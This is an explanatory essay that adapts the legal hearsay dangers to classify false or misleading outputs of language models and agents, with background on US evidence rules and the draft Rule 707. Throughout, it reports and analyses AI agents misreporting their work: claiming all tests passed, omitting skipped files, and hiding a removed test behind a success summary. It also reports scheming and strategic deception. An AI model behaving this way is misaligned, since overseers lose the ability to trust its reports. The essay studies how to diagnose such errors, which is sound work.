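# Sorting AI model failures into perception, memory, sincerity and narration errors

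## The four hearsay dangers and how lawyers applied them to machines

Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party offers in court to prove that what it asserts is true. American courts generally exclude hearsay, with more than two dozen exceptions, because the person who made the statement is not there for the opposing side to question, or cross-examine. The rule rests on an old analysis of four ways a person's report can mislead, which evidence lawyers call the hearsay dangers. The speaker may have perceived the event wrongly, remembered it wrongly, lied about it, or put a true belief into words that the listener misunderstands.

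Lawyers have since asked whether a machine's output can mislead in similar ways. For AI models that answer in ordinary sentences, a narrower and more practical question is whether the same four headings can sort false and misleading outputs by their cause. The cause matters because a misread document and a lie may need quite different remedies.

### Why courts distrust an absent speaker

The standard illustration of the dangers of hearsay is the 1603 treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, which Sevier (2015) retells in *Testing Tribe's Triangle*. The Crown accused Raleigh of plotting to overthrow James I. It opened its case with the purported confession of an alleged fellow conspirator, Baron Cobham, who was imprisoned nearby and who, Raleigh believed, had since recanted. Raleigh asked the Crown to produce Cobham, but it refused and instead called a boat pilot named Dyer, who testified that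 a Portuguese man in Lisbon had told him that Cobham and Raleigh would cut the king's throat. The jury convicted Raleigh in under fifteen minutes. Legal scholars believe that the framers of the US Constitution's Sixth Amendment, which lets criminal defendants confront the witnesses against them, had this trial in mind.

Dyer was present in court, but nobody could question the man in Lisbon, whose remark could have gone wrong in any of the four ways. He may have misheard someone else, confused an old rumour with a new one, or made the story up. Or he may have meant only that people were saying such things, and Dyer mistook a report of gossip for a report of fact.

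Edmund Morgan, a scholar of evidence law, set out the dangers in an influential 1948 Harvard Law Review article, *Hearsay Dangers and the Application of the Hearsay Concept*. All testimony carries these dangers, including testimony from the witness stand. Hearsay adds a second set, because both the witness and the absent speaker may have gone wrong and the opposing lawyer can cross-examine only the witness.

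### Tribe's testimonial triangle

Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, turned the list into a diagram he called the testimonial triangle, mainly as an aid for law students. Point A, at the lower left, is what the speaker said or did. Point B, at the top, is the speaker's belief. Point C, at the lower right, is the fact in the outside world that someone wants to prove. A juror who uses a statement as evidence of a fact goes from A to B and then to C, which Tribe describes as a trip into the speaker's head and out again.

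Each leg can fail in two ways. To get from the statement to the belief, the juror has to rule out ambiguity and insincerity, since the speaker may have meant something else or may not have believed what the words expressed. To get from the belief to the fact, the juror has to rule out faulty memory and faulty perception, either of which can make an honest, clear speaker wrong.

In Tribe's main example, nobody makes an assertion about the disputed fact. In 1971 the US government was about to carry out a nuclear test at Amchitka in Alaska. James Schlesinger, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site, in response to an invitation from the state's governor, who opposed the test. Suppose the outcome of a later lawsuit depends on whether the government took adequate safety precautions. The family trip is evidence that the blast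 was reasonably safe only because it suggests that Schlesinger believed so, even though it looks like plain circumstantial evidence. He was apparently trying to calm public fears, so the trip may not show what he really thought (the first leg). Even if he did think the test was safe, he may have forgotten some of the relevant data or misread them to begin with (the second leg).

The dangers do not arise when an inference goes directly from A to C. If a party offers a man's shout only to prove that he was conscious, it does not matter whether he was lying, confused or short-sighted.

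One of Tribe's footnotes is important for machines, which people often say have no beliefs. Tribe imagines a strict behaviourist who sees no need to talk about mental states and considers only how often facts like C accompany statements like A. Tribe doubts that this view is coherent, but adds that even someone who holds it should want to know about a speaker's use of language, tendency to lie and eyesight, because these affect the correlation between the statement and the fact. On that reading, the four dangers remain a useful list of things that can weaken the correlation, whatever one thinks about the belief at the top of the triangle.

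### Do listeners discount for the dangers?

One argument for excluding hearsay is that jurors will give it too much weight, because they will notice the flaws of the witness in front of them but overlook those of the absent speaker. Sevier tested this claim.

His first study recruited 687 people online and asked them to imagine themselves as jurors in a case about three stolen compact discs. A bystander testified that the manager of the music store had said, at the time of the theft, that the youth in the red hat took them. The bystander was the witness in court, and the manager was the absent speaker. In most versions, cross-examination of the bystander revealed one of the four kinds of defect in the bystander, the manager or both.

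| Danger | Defect in the bystander | Defect in the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Disliked the defendant and had argued with him | Yelled that he had always hated the boy in the red hat |
| Ambiguity | A Swede who sometimes mixes up English colour words | Had a foreign accent and kept correcting "green" to "red" |
| Perception | Was listening to heavy metal through earbuds when the manager spoke | Had left his glasses on the counter before going to watch the teenagers |
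| Memory | Had misremembered a major detail of the crime | Was unsure whether two or three discs had gone |

Sevier also varied whether the manager's remark was an excited shout, which is admissible under the hearsay rule, or a calm comment, which is not. Four dangers, three placements of the defect and two kinds of remark made 24 versions, and a control with no defect made 25.

Participants rated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the crime, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.45 with no defect, 3.88 when the manager's account was defective, 3.64 when the bystander's was, and 3.13 when both were. The difference between the two middle figures was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Contrary to the traditional argument, participants discounted the absent speaker about as much as the witness in court. Neither the kind of danger nor the admissibility of the remark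 made a statistically significant difference.

In the first study, the cross-examination revealed the defects to participants, which Sevier acknowledges may have drawn attention to the weaknesses of the hearsay. The study is therefore good evidence that people discount hearsay for a flaw they know about, but much weaker evidence that they would suspect one unprompted. The similar discounts also don't make the four dangers interchangeable, since it is hard to say how a grudge compares in seriousness with a forgotten pair of glasses.

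The second study, with 149 participants, removed the prompting. A stock boy saw a man in a blue ski cap rob a convenience store. Depending on the version, the jurors heard this from the stock boy, the store manager he told, the owner the manager told, or a co-owner the owner told. No lawyer cross-examined the witness, but the jurors still discounted the hearsay, and did so more steeply as the number of links increased. That reaction is sensible but general, since someone can trust a long chain less than a short one without knowing which link is weak or how.

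Sevier explains his results using psychological research on how people treat distant information and on unconscious goals. He concedes that other researchers have had trouble replicating some classic experiments on unconscious goals. His findings about jurors do not depend on this explanation.

### From witnesses to machines

Jurors who learn about the missing glasses can allow for them. With a machine, the comparable fact may be hidden in software that nobody in the courtroom can inspect, and courts have struggled to decide how to classify its output as evidence. *Machine Testimony*, Roth's 2017 Yale Law Journal article, discusses a case that shows the difficulty. Border officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado for re-entering the United States illegally. He maintained that he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had taken the coordinates of the spot from a GPS device and entered them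 into Google Earth, which placed a labelled "tack" on the map, north of the border. The defendant objected that the tack was hearsay. The federal appeals court agreed that it was a clear assertion, and that a tack placed by hand would have been classic hearsay. It still admitted the evidence, reasoning that a machine's assertion is the product of a mechanical process. The court thought any doubts about reliability were adequately addressed by the rules on authentication, which require proof that an item is what its proponent claims.

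Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, accepts that machine output is not hearsay but objects to treating it like a physical object. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and judge its properties for themselves, once a witness has established where it came from. They cannot do that with the position of a tack on a map. They have to rely on the source, and if the source does not deserve belief, they will draw the wrong conclusion however well they reason. Roth defines credibility as a source's worthiness of being believed, which does not require the source to have feelings or moral character. She thinks whether to test a machine's credibility depends on whether doing so helps courts reach accurate decisions, so the question of whether machines really think can stay open.

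Machine evidence doesn't raise the issue when the machine merely passes on what people have said or written, or when it is a tool. Roth counts a Fitbit as a source, because it senses something about the body and then displays the result of its own calculations, but not an Amazon Echo, which only records human voices.

Roth rejects the common reply that the programmer is the real speaker and the output is the programmer's hearsay, because the people who build or run a device have not witnessed the event it measures. She cites an appeals court's remark that the technicians running a gas chromatograph, an instrument for analysing blood samples, could not themselves affirm or deny that the blood contained drugs, because they had only the machine's data. The reply is weaker still for systems that learn from data, since their programmers often cannot predict what the systems will do. Roth does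 hold programmers partly responsible for what a machine conveys, much as a doctoral supervisor is partly responsible for an expert's opinions, but courts do not call the supervisor every time the expert testifies.

### The three black box dangers

In place of the four hearsay dangers Roth proposes three "black box dangers" for machines, each with human and mechanical causes.

For machines, falsehood by design takes the place of insincerity. A machine cannot intend to lie, but people can build one to give false information, as Volkswagen's engineers did with software that produced misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. A machine can also learn to give false information if deception helps it reach the goal its programmers set. Roth cites an experiment in which "hungry" robots learned, without instruction from their programmers, to suppress information that would have led other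 robots to a valuable food source.

In Roth's account of machines, inarticulateness replaces ambiguity, the danger that Morgan discussed as the use of language and other writers call narration. In Roth's example, a robbery victim tells the police he is "damn sure" he has picked out the right man, meaning about 80 per cent sure, but a juror who hears the phrase second-hand may take it to mean 99 per cent. The same problem arises when a diagnostic program names the "most likely" cause of death, because readers do not know how much uncertainty the designers allowed behind those words. Roth also counts physical faults as inarticulateness, such as a fading display on which an eight looks like a six, along with faults of placement. A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct correctly measures the air around it, but the reading misleads anyone who takes it for the temperature of the room.

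Analytical error is the broadest of the three categories. Roth chose the term over "misperception" because scholars still dispute how closely machine perception resembles human perception, and because many cruder machines "perceive" only in the sense that they take in and analyse data. She wanted a term for the machine counterparts of both perceptual and cognitive mistakes in people. The category includes coding errors and poor assumptions, such as those that could arise when a breath tester has to distinguish drinking alcohol from acetone, which looks similar to an infrared sensor. The category also includes the fatal Tesla crash in which, on one of the company's theories, the car's radar detected a truck trailer but the software discounted it to avoid false braking. Faulty inferences from training data count too. A system trained on three hundred police encounters might infer that anyone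 who shakes hands three times in a row is dealing in drugs.

Memory has no counterpart on the list. Roth writes that machines do not suffer from memory loss, which is reasonable for the devices she mainly had in view. A breath tester, for example, analyses the breath it has just received and does not need to recall anything. The claim fits language models less well, because they answer many questions from what they absorbed in training, sometimes wrongly. Roth's scheme would presumably class those failures as analytical errors. Treating them as a separate category of memory errors goes a step beyond her article.

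Roth connects her list to Tribe's diagram in footnote 84. The triangle for machines runs from A, the machine's action or utterance, to R, the result of its process, to C, the conclusion that result points to. R replaces the speaker's belief, which keeps Tribe's two legs without requiring the machine to have a mind. Falsehood by design and inarticulateness can undermine the inference from A to R, because the output may not convey the result the machine computed. Analytical error can undermine the inference from R to C, because a faithfully conveyed result may still be wrong. The diagram assumes that one can, at least in principle, distinguish what the machine computed from what it output.

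Examples in the same footnote show that these categories overlap. Roth considers a breath tester that displays 0.09 per cent when the driver's blood alcohol is lower. The error would be falsehood by design if deceptive programming caused it, and inarticulateness if miscalibration did. If the device had sampled alcohol left in the mouth instead of air from deep in the lungs, she calls the fault "ambiguity or analytical error", without choosing between them. Misplaced confidence is also hard to classify. She treats an undisclosed tolerance for uncertainty as inarticulateness, but describes a probability that doesn't match the true frequency of the event as either analytical error or falsehood by design. Someone who saw only the displayed number could not tell any of these cases apart.

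### Where American law stands in late 2026

Roth's article proposed safeguards such as access to software before trial and ways to impeach a machine in court. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she argued that the federal rules still give litigants too little opportunity to challenge information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. She grouped machine output with the statements of absent speakers and information conveyed by animals.

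The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to those rules, has worked on AI for three years. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, its chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman (2026), explains that Rule 702, which requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, covers AI when an expert relies on it. The committee is concerned that the rule does not clearly cover a party who offers the output without an expert, for instance through a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply either, because the law's solution to hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

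Its answer was a new Rule 707, which would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The proposal was open to comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments, in addition to testimony at two hearings. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some saw no need for a rule yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth, who also testified, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a more precise term and told those who feared the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert that current law already does.

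On May 7, 2026, the committee rewrote the rule and then held it back. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and requires a party to give notice before using the evidence. Furman reports that the committee wanted technology specialists to examine this version before any second round of public comment. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the Standing Committee, the next body up, took no action in June and sent the rule back for more study. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 to consider whether the draft AI rules are necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys,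 Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version to take effect more than three years away, even if officials revive the project.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School wants to go back to hearsay. In the abstract of his forthcoming Harvard Law Review article, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a human bystander had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would apply. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The exceptions to the rule would then separate the AI statements that courts should admit from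 those they should exclude. (He writes that the federal proposal "did not survive" public comment. That is true of the "machine-generated" version, although the redraft is still under study.)

There are serious objections. Roth argued in 2017 against a broad exclusionary rule for machines modelled on hearsay, partly because the existing rule is built around the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, none of which suits a machine. According to a post on Pace University's advocacy blog, most of the exceptions also assume a human speaker. The law admits an excited utterance, for example, because a startled person has little chance to invent anything, but an AI system cannot be startled. The objection is weaker for the business records exception, which relies on the routine of record-keeping, because software can follow a routine too.

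The two proposals would lead a court to examine different sources of error. Rule 707 would treat AI like an expert, so the court would examine its data and methods. The problems listed in the rule's draft explanatory note are unintended uses of the system, analytical error, inaccurate or biased data, and processes that nobody can interpret. Most of these concern the step from the machine's result to the fact, and none corresponds to insincerity. Bellin's proposal would bring AI statements under hearsay doctrine, which developed around all four dangers.

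### Terms for language models

The draft Rule 707 uses a 2020 statute's definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. This definition covers a great deal of software, and finding the cause of a chatbot's bad answer requires a more specific vocabulary.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Many current models also accept images and sound. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model retains information from its training data only in these weights. They are not a searchable archive,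 although some models can reproduce particular passages word for word.

The context window is the amount of material a model can take into account at one time. The material the model receives for a task is its input, which includes the user's question, the developer's instructions, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and any search results. A date in an answer may come from a document in the input or from the weights, and the answer often doesn't show which.

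Many models write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This often helps them reach a better answer, but it may not be an accurate account of how they got there.

Reinforcement learning usually follows the first form of training. The model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check. If a false statement gets a high score, this process can reinforce it, much as in Roth's example of the robots and the food.

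An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, over many steps and reports on what it did. Its report is closer to a witness's testimony than most other model outputs are, because the reader usually did not watch the work.

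## Defining the four errors for a language model and the order of the tests

Suppose an agent reports that "all tests passed" and the software fails an hour later. The agent may have misread the test log, relied on a result from an older version of the code, concealed a failure, or run only some of the tests without making that clear. Because the report is worded the same in each case, an investigator also needs to know what input the model had and what the reader understood, both of which Tribe's triangle of statement, belief and fact leaves out.

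The definitions below adapt the legal dangers to language models and do not come from any single source. They divide Roth's "analytical error" into perception and memory errors, and they identify insincerity by the presence of an incentive.

### Five things to establish

An investigator should first settle which fact is at issue, because that can decide whether there is an error at all. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a paper on hallucinations (false or unsupported output from a language model), gives the example of a document that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998. Google was founded in 1998, so the model has made an error only if the user wanted to know what the document said.

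The next entries are the input, including any tool results, and the statement, meaning the exact words the model produced. The reader's understanding needs a separate entry because people often conclude more than the words literally mean.

The model's belief is the hardest of the five to establish. Here, "belief" means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing rewards another answer, and doesn't imply that the model has a mind. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues define "default belief" very similarly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They asked a model each question five times, with only a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, and looked for a consistent answer. They then discarded the questions the model got wrong, because they wanted to study knowledge it demonstrably had. Someone investigating a failure should keep those questions, since a consistent wrong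 answer is the best sign of an honest mistake. If the five answers disagree, the model has no belief in this sense to hide, and the investigator can go straight to finding out where the wrong answer came from.

Role-play complicates the definition. A model that normally describes the Earth as round will deny it when told to speak as a flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues count the denial as a lie, because it contradicts the default assistant's answer and exposes users to the same false content. That is sensible for a monitor that has to flag falsehoods, but it is too broad for finding the cause of a misleading output, because a user who asked for a flat-earther has not drawn a false conclusion.

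We can find out what a model believes by asking a neutral question, one about the same fact but without the pressure or incentive. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, warns against changing the belief while testing it. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" arguably doesn't change the belief, but starting it with part of the answer may. The wording of the question matters for the same reason. "Which tests failed?" suggests that some did, so "What was the result of each test?" is more neutral. Even a careful question isn't conclusive, and *Did you lie?* doesn't present any method as sufficient by itself.

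Each of the four errors is a break between two of the five things.

| Error | What comes apart | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Input and belief | The needed information was in the input and the model misread it |
| Memory | Fact and belief | The information had to come from training or saved notes |
| Sincerity | Belief and statement | An incentive explains the gap |
| Narration | Belief and the reader's understanding | The belief was right and no incentive explains the gap |

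None of the four errors covers an input that misstates the facts. If a customer gives a model a forged invoice and the model accurately reports the total printed on it, the reader ends up with a false belief even though the model has not misread, forgotten or hidden anything.

### Perception or memory: was the information in the input?

Perception and memory errors both leave the model with a wrong belief. To tell them apart, the investigator checks whether the exact input the model had when it wrote the statement contained the needed information. If it did, the model misread it, which is a perception error. Otherwise, the model had to recall the information and made a memory error.

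The words "as it stood" matter in long tasks. An agent may read a test log correctly in the first hour and lose it by the fifth, because the context window has filled up and the software running the agent has deleted older material or replaced it with a summary. A wrong report about the log is then a memory error. If the full log is still in the context window, the same report is a perception error, however long ago the agent first read it. The same rule applies when an agent starts a new session with an empty context window and depends on notes from the previous one.

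Hallucination researchers have made similar distinctions for years, but have repeatedly changed them. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term first referred to machine translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. They later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

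Chatbots often have no source document, so two widely cited surveys broadened the definition of hallucination to include factual errors about the world. One survey split hallucinations into failures of faithfulness, where the output departs from its source or instructions, and failures of factuality, where it is wrong about the world. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark by Yejin Bang and colleagues, returned to the older terms but redefined them. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts an argument by Augenstein and colleagues that supports this change. The argument is that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while people can judge hallucination by comparing the answer with the evidence the model was supposed to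 use.

The definitions in *HalluLens* come close to perception and memory errors. The split between faithfulness and factuality matches them less well, because it depends on how the text compares with a standard, not on how the model produced it. Most perception errors make the text unfaithful to its source, and most memory errors make it factually wrong. But a model that reads a contract correctly and then misstates the price to please a customer is also unfaithful to its source, even though it made no perception error. A model that accurately repeats a mistake in the contract says something factually wrong without making any of the four errors. *The Map of Misbelief* makes a related criticism, that the split confuses the cause of an error with the standard for judging it.

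### Sincerity or narration: does the gap change with the incentive?

In both sincerity and narration errors, the model's belief is right but the reader ends up with a wrong one. To tell the two apart, the investigator reruns the task, changing only the incentive. If the gap between the model's belief and its statement shrinks or disappears, the incentive explains the gap and the error is a sincerity error. If the gap stays the same, it is a narration error. Both versions need repeating because a model's output varies from run to run.

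*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) formalises this comparison. P(truth) is the total probability that the model answers a question correctly. The probability of hallucination is 1 − P(truth). The probability of lying is 1 − P(truth | lying intent), the chance of a wrong answer when the model knows the right one but has an instruction or an incentive to give another. Suppose a model answers 5 per cent of a set of questions wrongly when asked plainly, and 60 per cent when a false answer would help it close a sale. The incentive accounts for the difference of 55 percentage points.

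Some researchers define dishonesty more broadly. *HACK* (2025) calls answers "dishonest" when they do not match the model's internal knowledge, following a distinction by Evans and colleagues between departing from one's beliefs and being wrong. Under the definitions used here, departing from a belief is not enough to make an answer dishonest. A model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one for no discernible reason makes a narration error, like the music-store manager in Sevier's experiment who said "green" and corrected himself to "red".

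The same rule applies when the model leaves something out. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. In 67.9 per cent of runs the agent did not read every file. In 80.4 per cent of those runs the report was misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the files it had skipped. This criterion requires no inference about intent, which makes the count more dependable, but the 80.4 per cent may therefore include agents that concealed the gap, wrote a careless summary or had lost track of what they had read.

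To classify one of these omissions, an investigator would first ask the agent neutrally which files it had opened. If the agent answers correctly, the investigator would repeat the review, this time telling the agent that a partial review is acceptable. If the agent now mentions the unread files, the original omission was a sincerity error, and if it still leaves them out, it was a narration error.

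The test is better at detecting sincerity errors than at ruling them out. Training may have rewarded confident claims of success so consistently that the model keeps making them when the instructions change. A gap that changes with the incentive is therefore good evidence of a sincerity error, but a gap that does not change is weaker evidence of a narration error.

### Why meaning comes first

The tests work best in a fixed order: what the statement meant, then what the model believed, then where the belief came from.

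Meaning comes first because the investigator can't tell what to ask the model without knowing which claim misled the reader. "All tests passed" may refer to every test in the project or only to those the agent ran. If the agent ran a fifth of them and those all passed, an investigator who asks only about those will confirm something nobody disputed. The question has to be about the fact the reader got wrong. Even if the words were literally true, the model may still have been insincere, because a true statement can be used to conceal something.

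The investigator tests what the model believes before looking for the source of a false belief, because the model may not have one. An investigator who starts with the input may find three failures in the test log and conclude that the agent overlooked them, when it read the log correctly and reported something else. If the model answers the neutral question correctly, the investigator uses the incentive test to distinguish a sincerity error from a narration error. The investigator needs to search the input only if the model's answers are consistently wrong or inconsistent.

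### One sentence, four errors

In the following illustration the agent's statement is always "all tests passed".

| Error | What happened | Reply to a neutral question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The log showed three failures and the model misread it | All passed | The log is still in the input |
| Memory | Three tests failed early on, and the model later recalled a clean run | All passed | The log is no longer in the input |
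| Sincerity | The model read the failures, but only a clean run counted as finishing the job | Three failed | It reports the failures when an unfinished job is acceptable |
| Narration | The model ran 40 of 200 tests and all 40 passed | 160 did not run | It uses the same wording whatever the incentive |

Real reports are harder to classify. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined conversations between developers and coding agents from SWE-chat, a public collection. Of the 435 work reports they sampled, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one claim that contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what those records established.

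In one conversation, an agent ran a program that checks code for faults but kept only the line of output saying that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean." The program can print that line even when it has found faults, and a later check did find a formatting error. This looks like a perception error, because the agent treated a record of a completed run as a clean result. But the agent had filtered out the part of the output that would have listed any faults, so rereading its input more carefully would have shown only that the result was unknown.

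Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result named an older version of the code. The report's wording doesn't show whether this was a perception error or a memory error. If the result was still in the input when the agent wrote its report, the agent misread which version it described, which is a perception error. If the result had dropped out of the context window, it was a memory error.

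A third agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally". The plugin hung on the next attempt. If the agent knew how little the test covered and failed to convey it, this was a narration error. But the agent may have expected the plugin to start, in which case it read the result correctly and drew a bad conclusion. Roth's category of analytical error would cover that, but none of the four headings fits it well.

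Yang and colleagues found these detailed cases by looking for agents that admitted a mistake after a user challenged them. An agent may concede simply because the user objected, so the researchers also compared each claim with the records. They left 56 of 395 claims unclassified because the records were inconclusive.

The clearest candidate for a sincerity error comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study of 8,600 coding sessions. An agent updating a set of tests noted in its written reasoning that it had removed a failing one, but wrote "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick, in its summary to the user. The reasoning is good evidence that the model had information about the removed test available when it wrote the summary. It does not establish why the model did not mention the removal. Finding that out would require a rerun in which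 an incomplete conversion was acceptable. Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 per cent of sessions.

### How much does a contradiction prove?

An agent that reports that all tests passed, then says that three failed when asked a neutral question, may not have lied. A method from evidence law shows why. Richard Friedman's *Route Analysis of Credibility and Hearsay* (1987), which Roth adapts to machines in the same footnote as Tribe's triangle, draws a "truth path" from an event, X, to a witness who testifies to X. It then traces the other routes by which a witness could give the same testimony when X had not happened, each involving one of the testimonial failings. The listener hears only the testimony and has to judge which route led to it.

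Assigning a frequency to each route lets a reader calculate how likely each one is. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 100 out of 1,000 agent reports mislead their readers. Someone asks the agent a neutral question about each of the 100, and some of the replies contradict the reports.

| Route | Misleading reports | Share contradicted | Expected contradictions | Share of all contradictions |
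|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 20 | 5% | 1 | 3% |
| Memory | 30 | 20% | 6 | 16% |
| Sincerity | 5 | 80% | 4 | 11% |
| Narration | 45 | 60% | 27 | 71% |
| Total | 100 | | 38 | |

The rates differ for plausible reasons. A model that misread a log will usually misread it again, so its answer rarely changes. Answers that depend on recall are less stable. A model that concealed a failure will often admit it once it has no incentive to hide it. After a narration error, a model tends to state the correct belief that its original wording obscured when asked directly.

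Sincerity errors are the most likely to lead to a contradiction, at 80 per cent. But because they are rare, they account for only 4 of the 38 contradictions, about 11 per cent, while narration errors account for 27, about 71 per cent. A contradiction roughly doubles the probability of a sincerity error, from 5 to 11 per cent, which is enough to justify a further test but too little to accuse the model of insincerity.

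The incentive test can give the stronger evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that changing the incentive removes the contradiction in 90 per cent of the sincerity cases and, by chance, in 10 per cent of the others. Of the 38 contradictions, about 3.6 sincerity cases and 3.4 others would give a positive result. Even when two tests both indicate a sincerity error, the probability of one would be only slightly above one half.

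These results depend heavily on how common each error is. If sincerity errors made up 40 of the 100 misleading reports, a contradiction would be much stronger evidence of a sincerity error. Applying the method to real outputs would require the frequency of each error for the particular model and task. Tosato counts misleading reports, as do Yang and colleagues, but neither sorts them by these four causes, so their counts don't provide those frequencies.

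### A rival scheme

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, classify many of the same outputs differently. They count an output as deception if it systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whether or not anything like intent lies behind it. Their scheme has three main dimensions:

- Goal-directedness runs from behavioural deception, which is a side effect of training, to strategic deception, where the model selects a misleading output because it advances an objective.
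- The object is what the output misrepresents, such as the outside world, the model's confidence, its reasoning, its sources or its abilities. Promises and stated goals count as objects only in strategic deception.
- The mechanism is fabrication, omission or pragmatic distortion, which means misleading someone with a technically true statement through framing or emphasis.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce something plausible. It may have access to negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may make the claim to serve an objective, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues place the first two cases at the behavioural end of their scale and the third at the strategic end. Under the four-way scheme,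 however, the first case is a memory error. The second and third are both sincerity errors, provided that the model believes the evidence is poor and changes its answer when the incentive changes.

The four-way scheme therefore merges behavioural and strategic deception, which Shi and colleagues have good reason to keep apart. They argue that developers can reduce behavioural deception by changing what training rewards, whereas strategic deception requires them to constrain the model's objectives and limit its awareness of its situation. They also require more evidence before calling deception strategic. There must be signs that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and that it chose the output for that reason. The model's response to incentives is only one kind of evidence they would consider, along with its written reasoning, its internal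 activity and whether its actions match its stated intentions.

However, their scheme does not distinguish perception errors from memory errors. If the model had misread a clinical trial attached to the conversation, the error would count as behavioural fabrication about the world, just as if the model had misremembered the trial from training. Someone fixing the problem would want to know which had happened, because rereading the attachment can expose a misreading but not a faulty memory. Their scheme also divides narration errors among all three mechanisms: false confidence counts as fabrication, a missing caveat as omission and a slanted summary as pragmatic distortion. This helps anyone repairing the wording, since each fault needs a different correction.

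Shi and colleagues used their scheme to classify 50 benchmarks, or standard tests for models. They coded 29 as behavioural, 20 as strategic (including MASK, which tests honesty under pressure) and one as ambiguous. Twenty-one benchmarks tested claims about the outside world, while only three tested attribution to sources. By their count, 18 per cent tested omission, and three benchmarks covered pragmatic distortion, though not as their main subject. They write that every benchmark tested fabrication, but their table lists AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, under omission alone. This exception barely changes the imbalance. They attribute the neglect of omission and pragmatic distortion partly to difficulty, because testing for omission requires specifying what the model should have said, and testing for pragmatic distortion requires judging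 what a reader would infer.

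## Narration errors: checking what the output said and what the reader took from it

The robbery victim in Roth's example says he is "damn sure" and means about 80 per cent, but the jury takes him to mean 99 per cent. If a hundred witnesses used the phrase as he does, about twenty would have picked the wrong man, while the jury would expect only one mistake. The victim would explain what he meant under cross-examination, but a police officer who repeats his phrase in court can't. Roth sees a similar problem in DNA software that prints a match statistic without an estimate of how large the sampling error might be in the population figures behind it.

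Language models make the same kind of error. The most studied case is wording that conveys too much or too little confidence. A report can also mislead by leaving something out, dropping the qualifications in its source, or misrepresenting how the model reached its answer.

### Words of confidence

If a model chooses a word that does not match its own confidence, or the reader takes the word to mean something else, that is a narration error. An overconfident model that reports its confidence faithfully has a different problem, which Roth also distinguishes from ambiguity. Studies of calibration, or how well stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, often measure these problems together, so a poor calibration score does not prove a narration error.

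In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked only at the model's choice of words. They let each model's own usage define what its words meant, because a model that says "perhaps" whenever it is 90 per cent confident is consistent, and a reader could learn what it means by the word. They ran 13 models on 11 sets of questions and told them to use no more than one hedge (a word or phrase that signals uncertainty) per sentence. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model check how many contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. The value of a hedge such as "I think" was the average confidence of all the sentences containing it, calculated separately for each model and set of questions.

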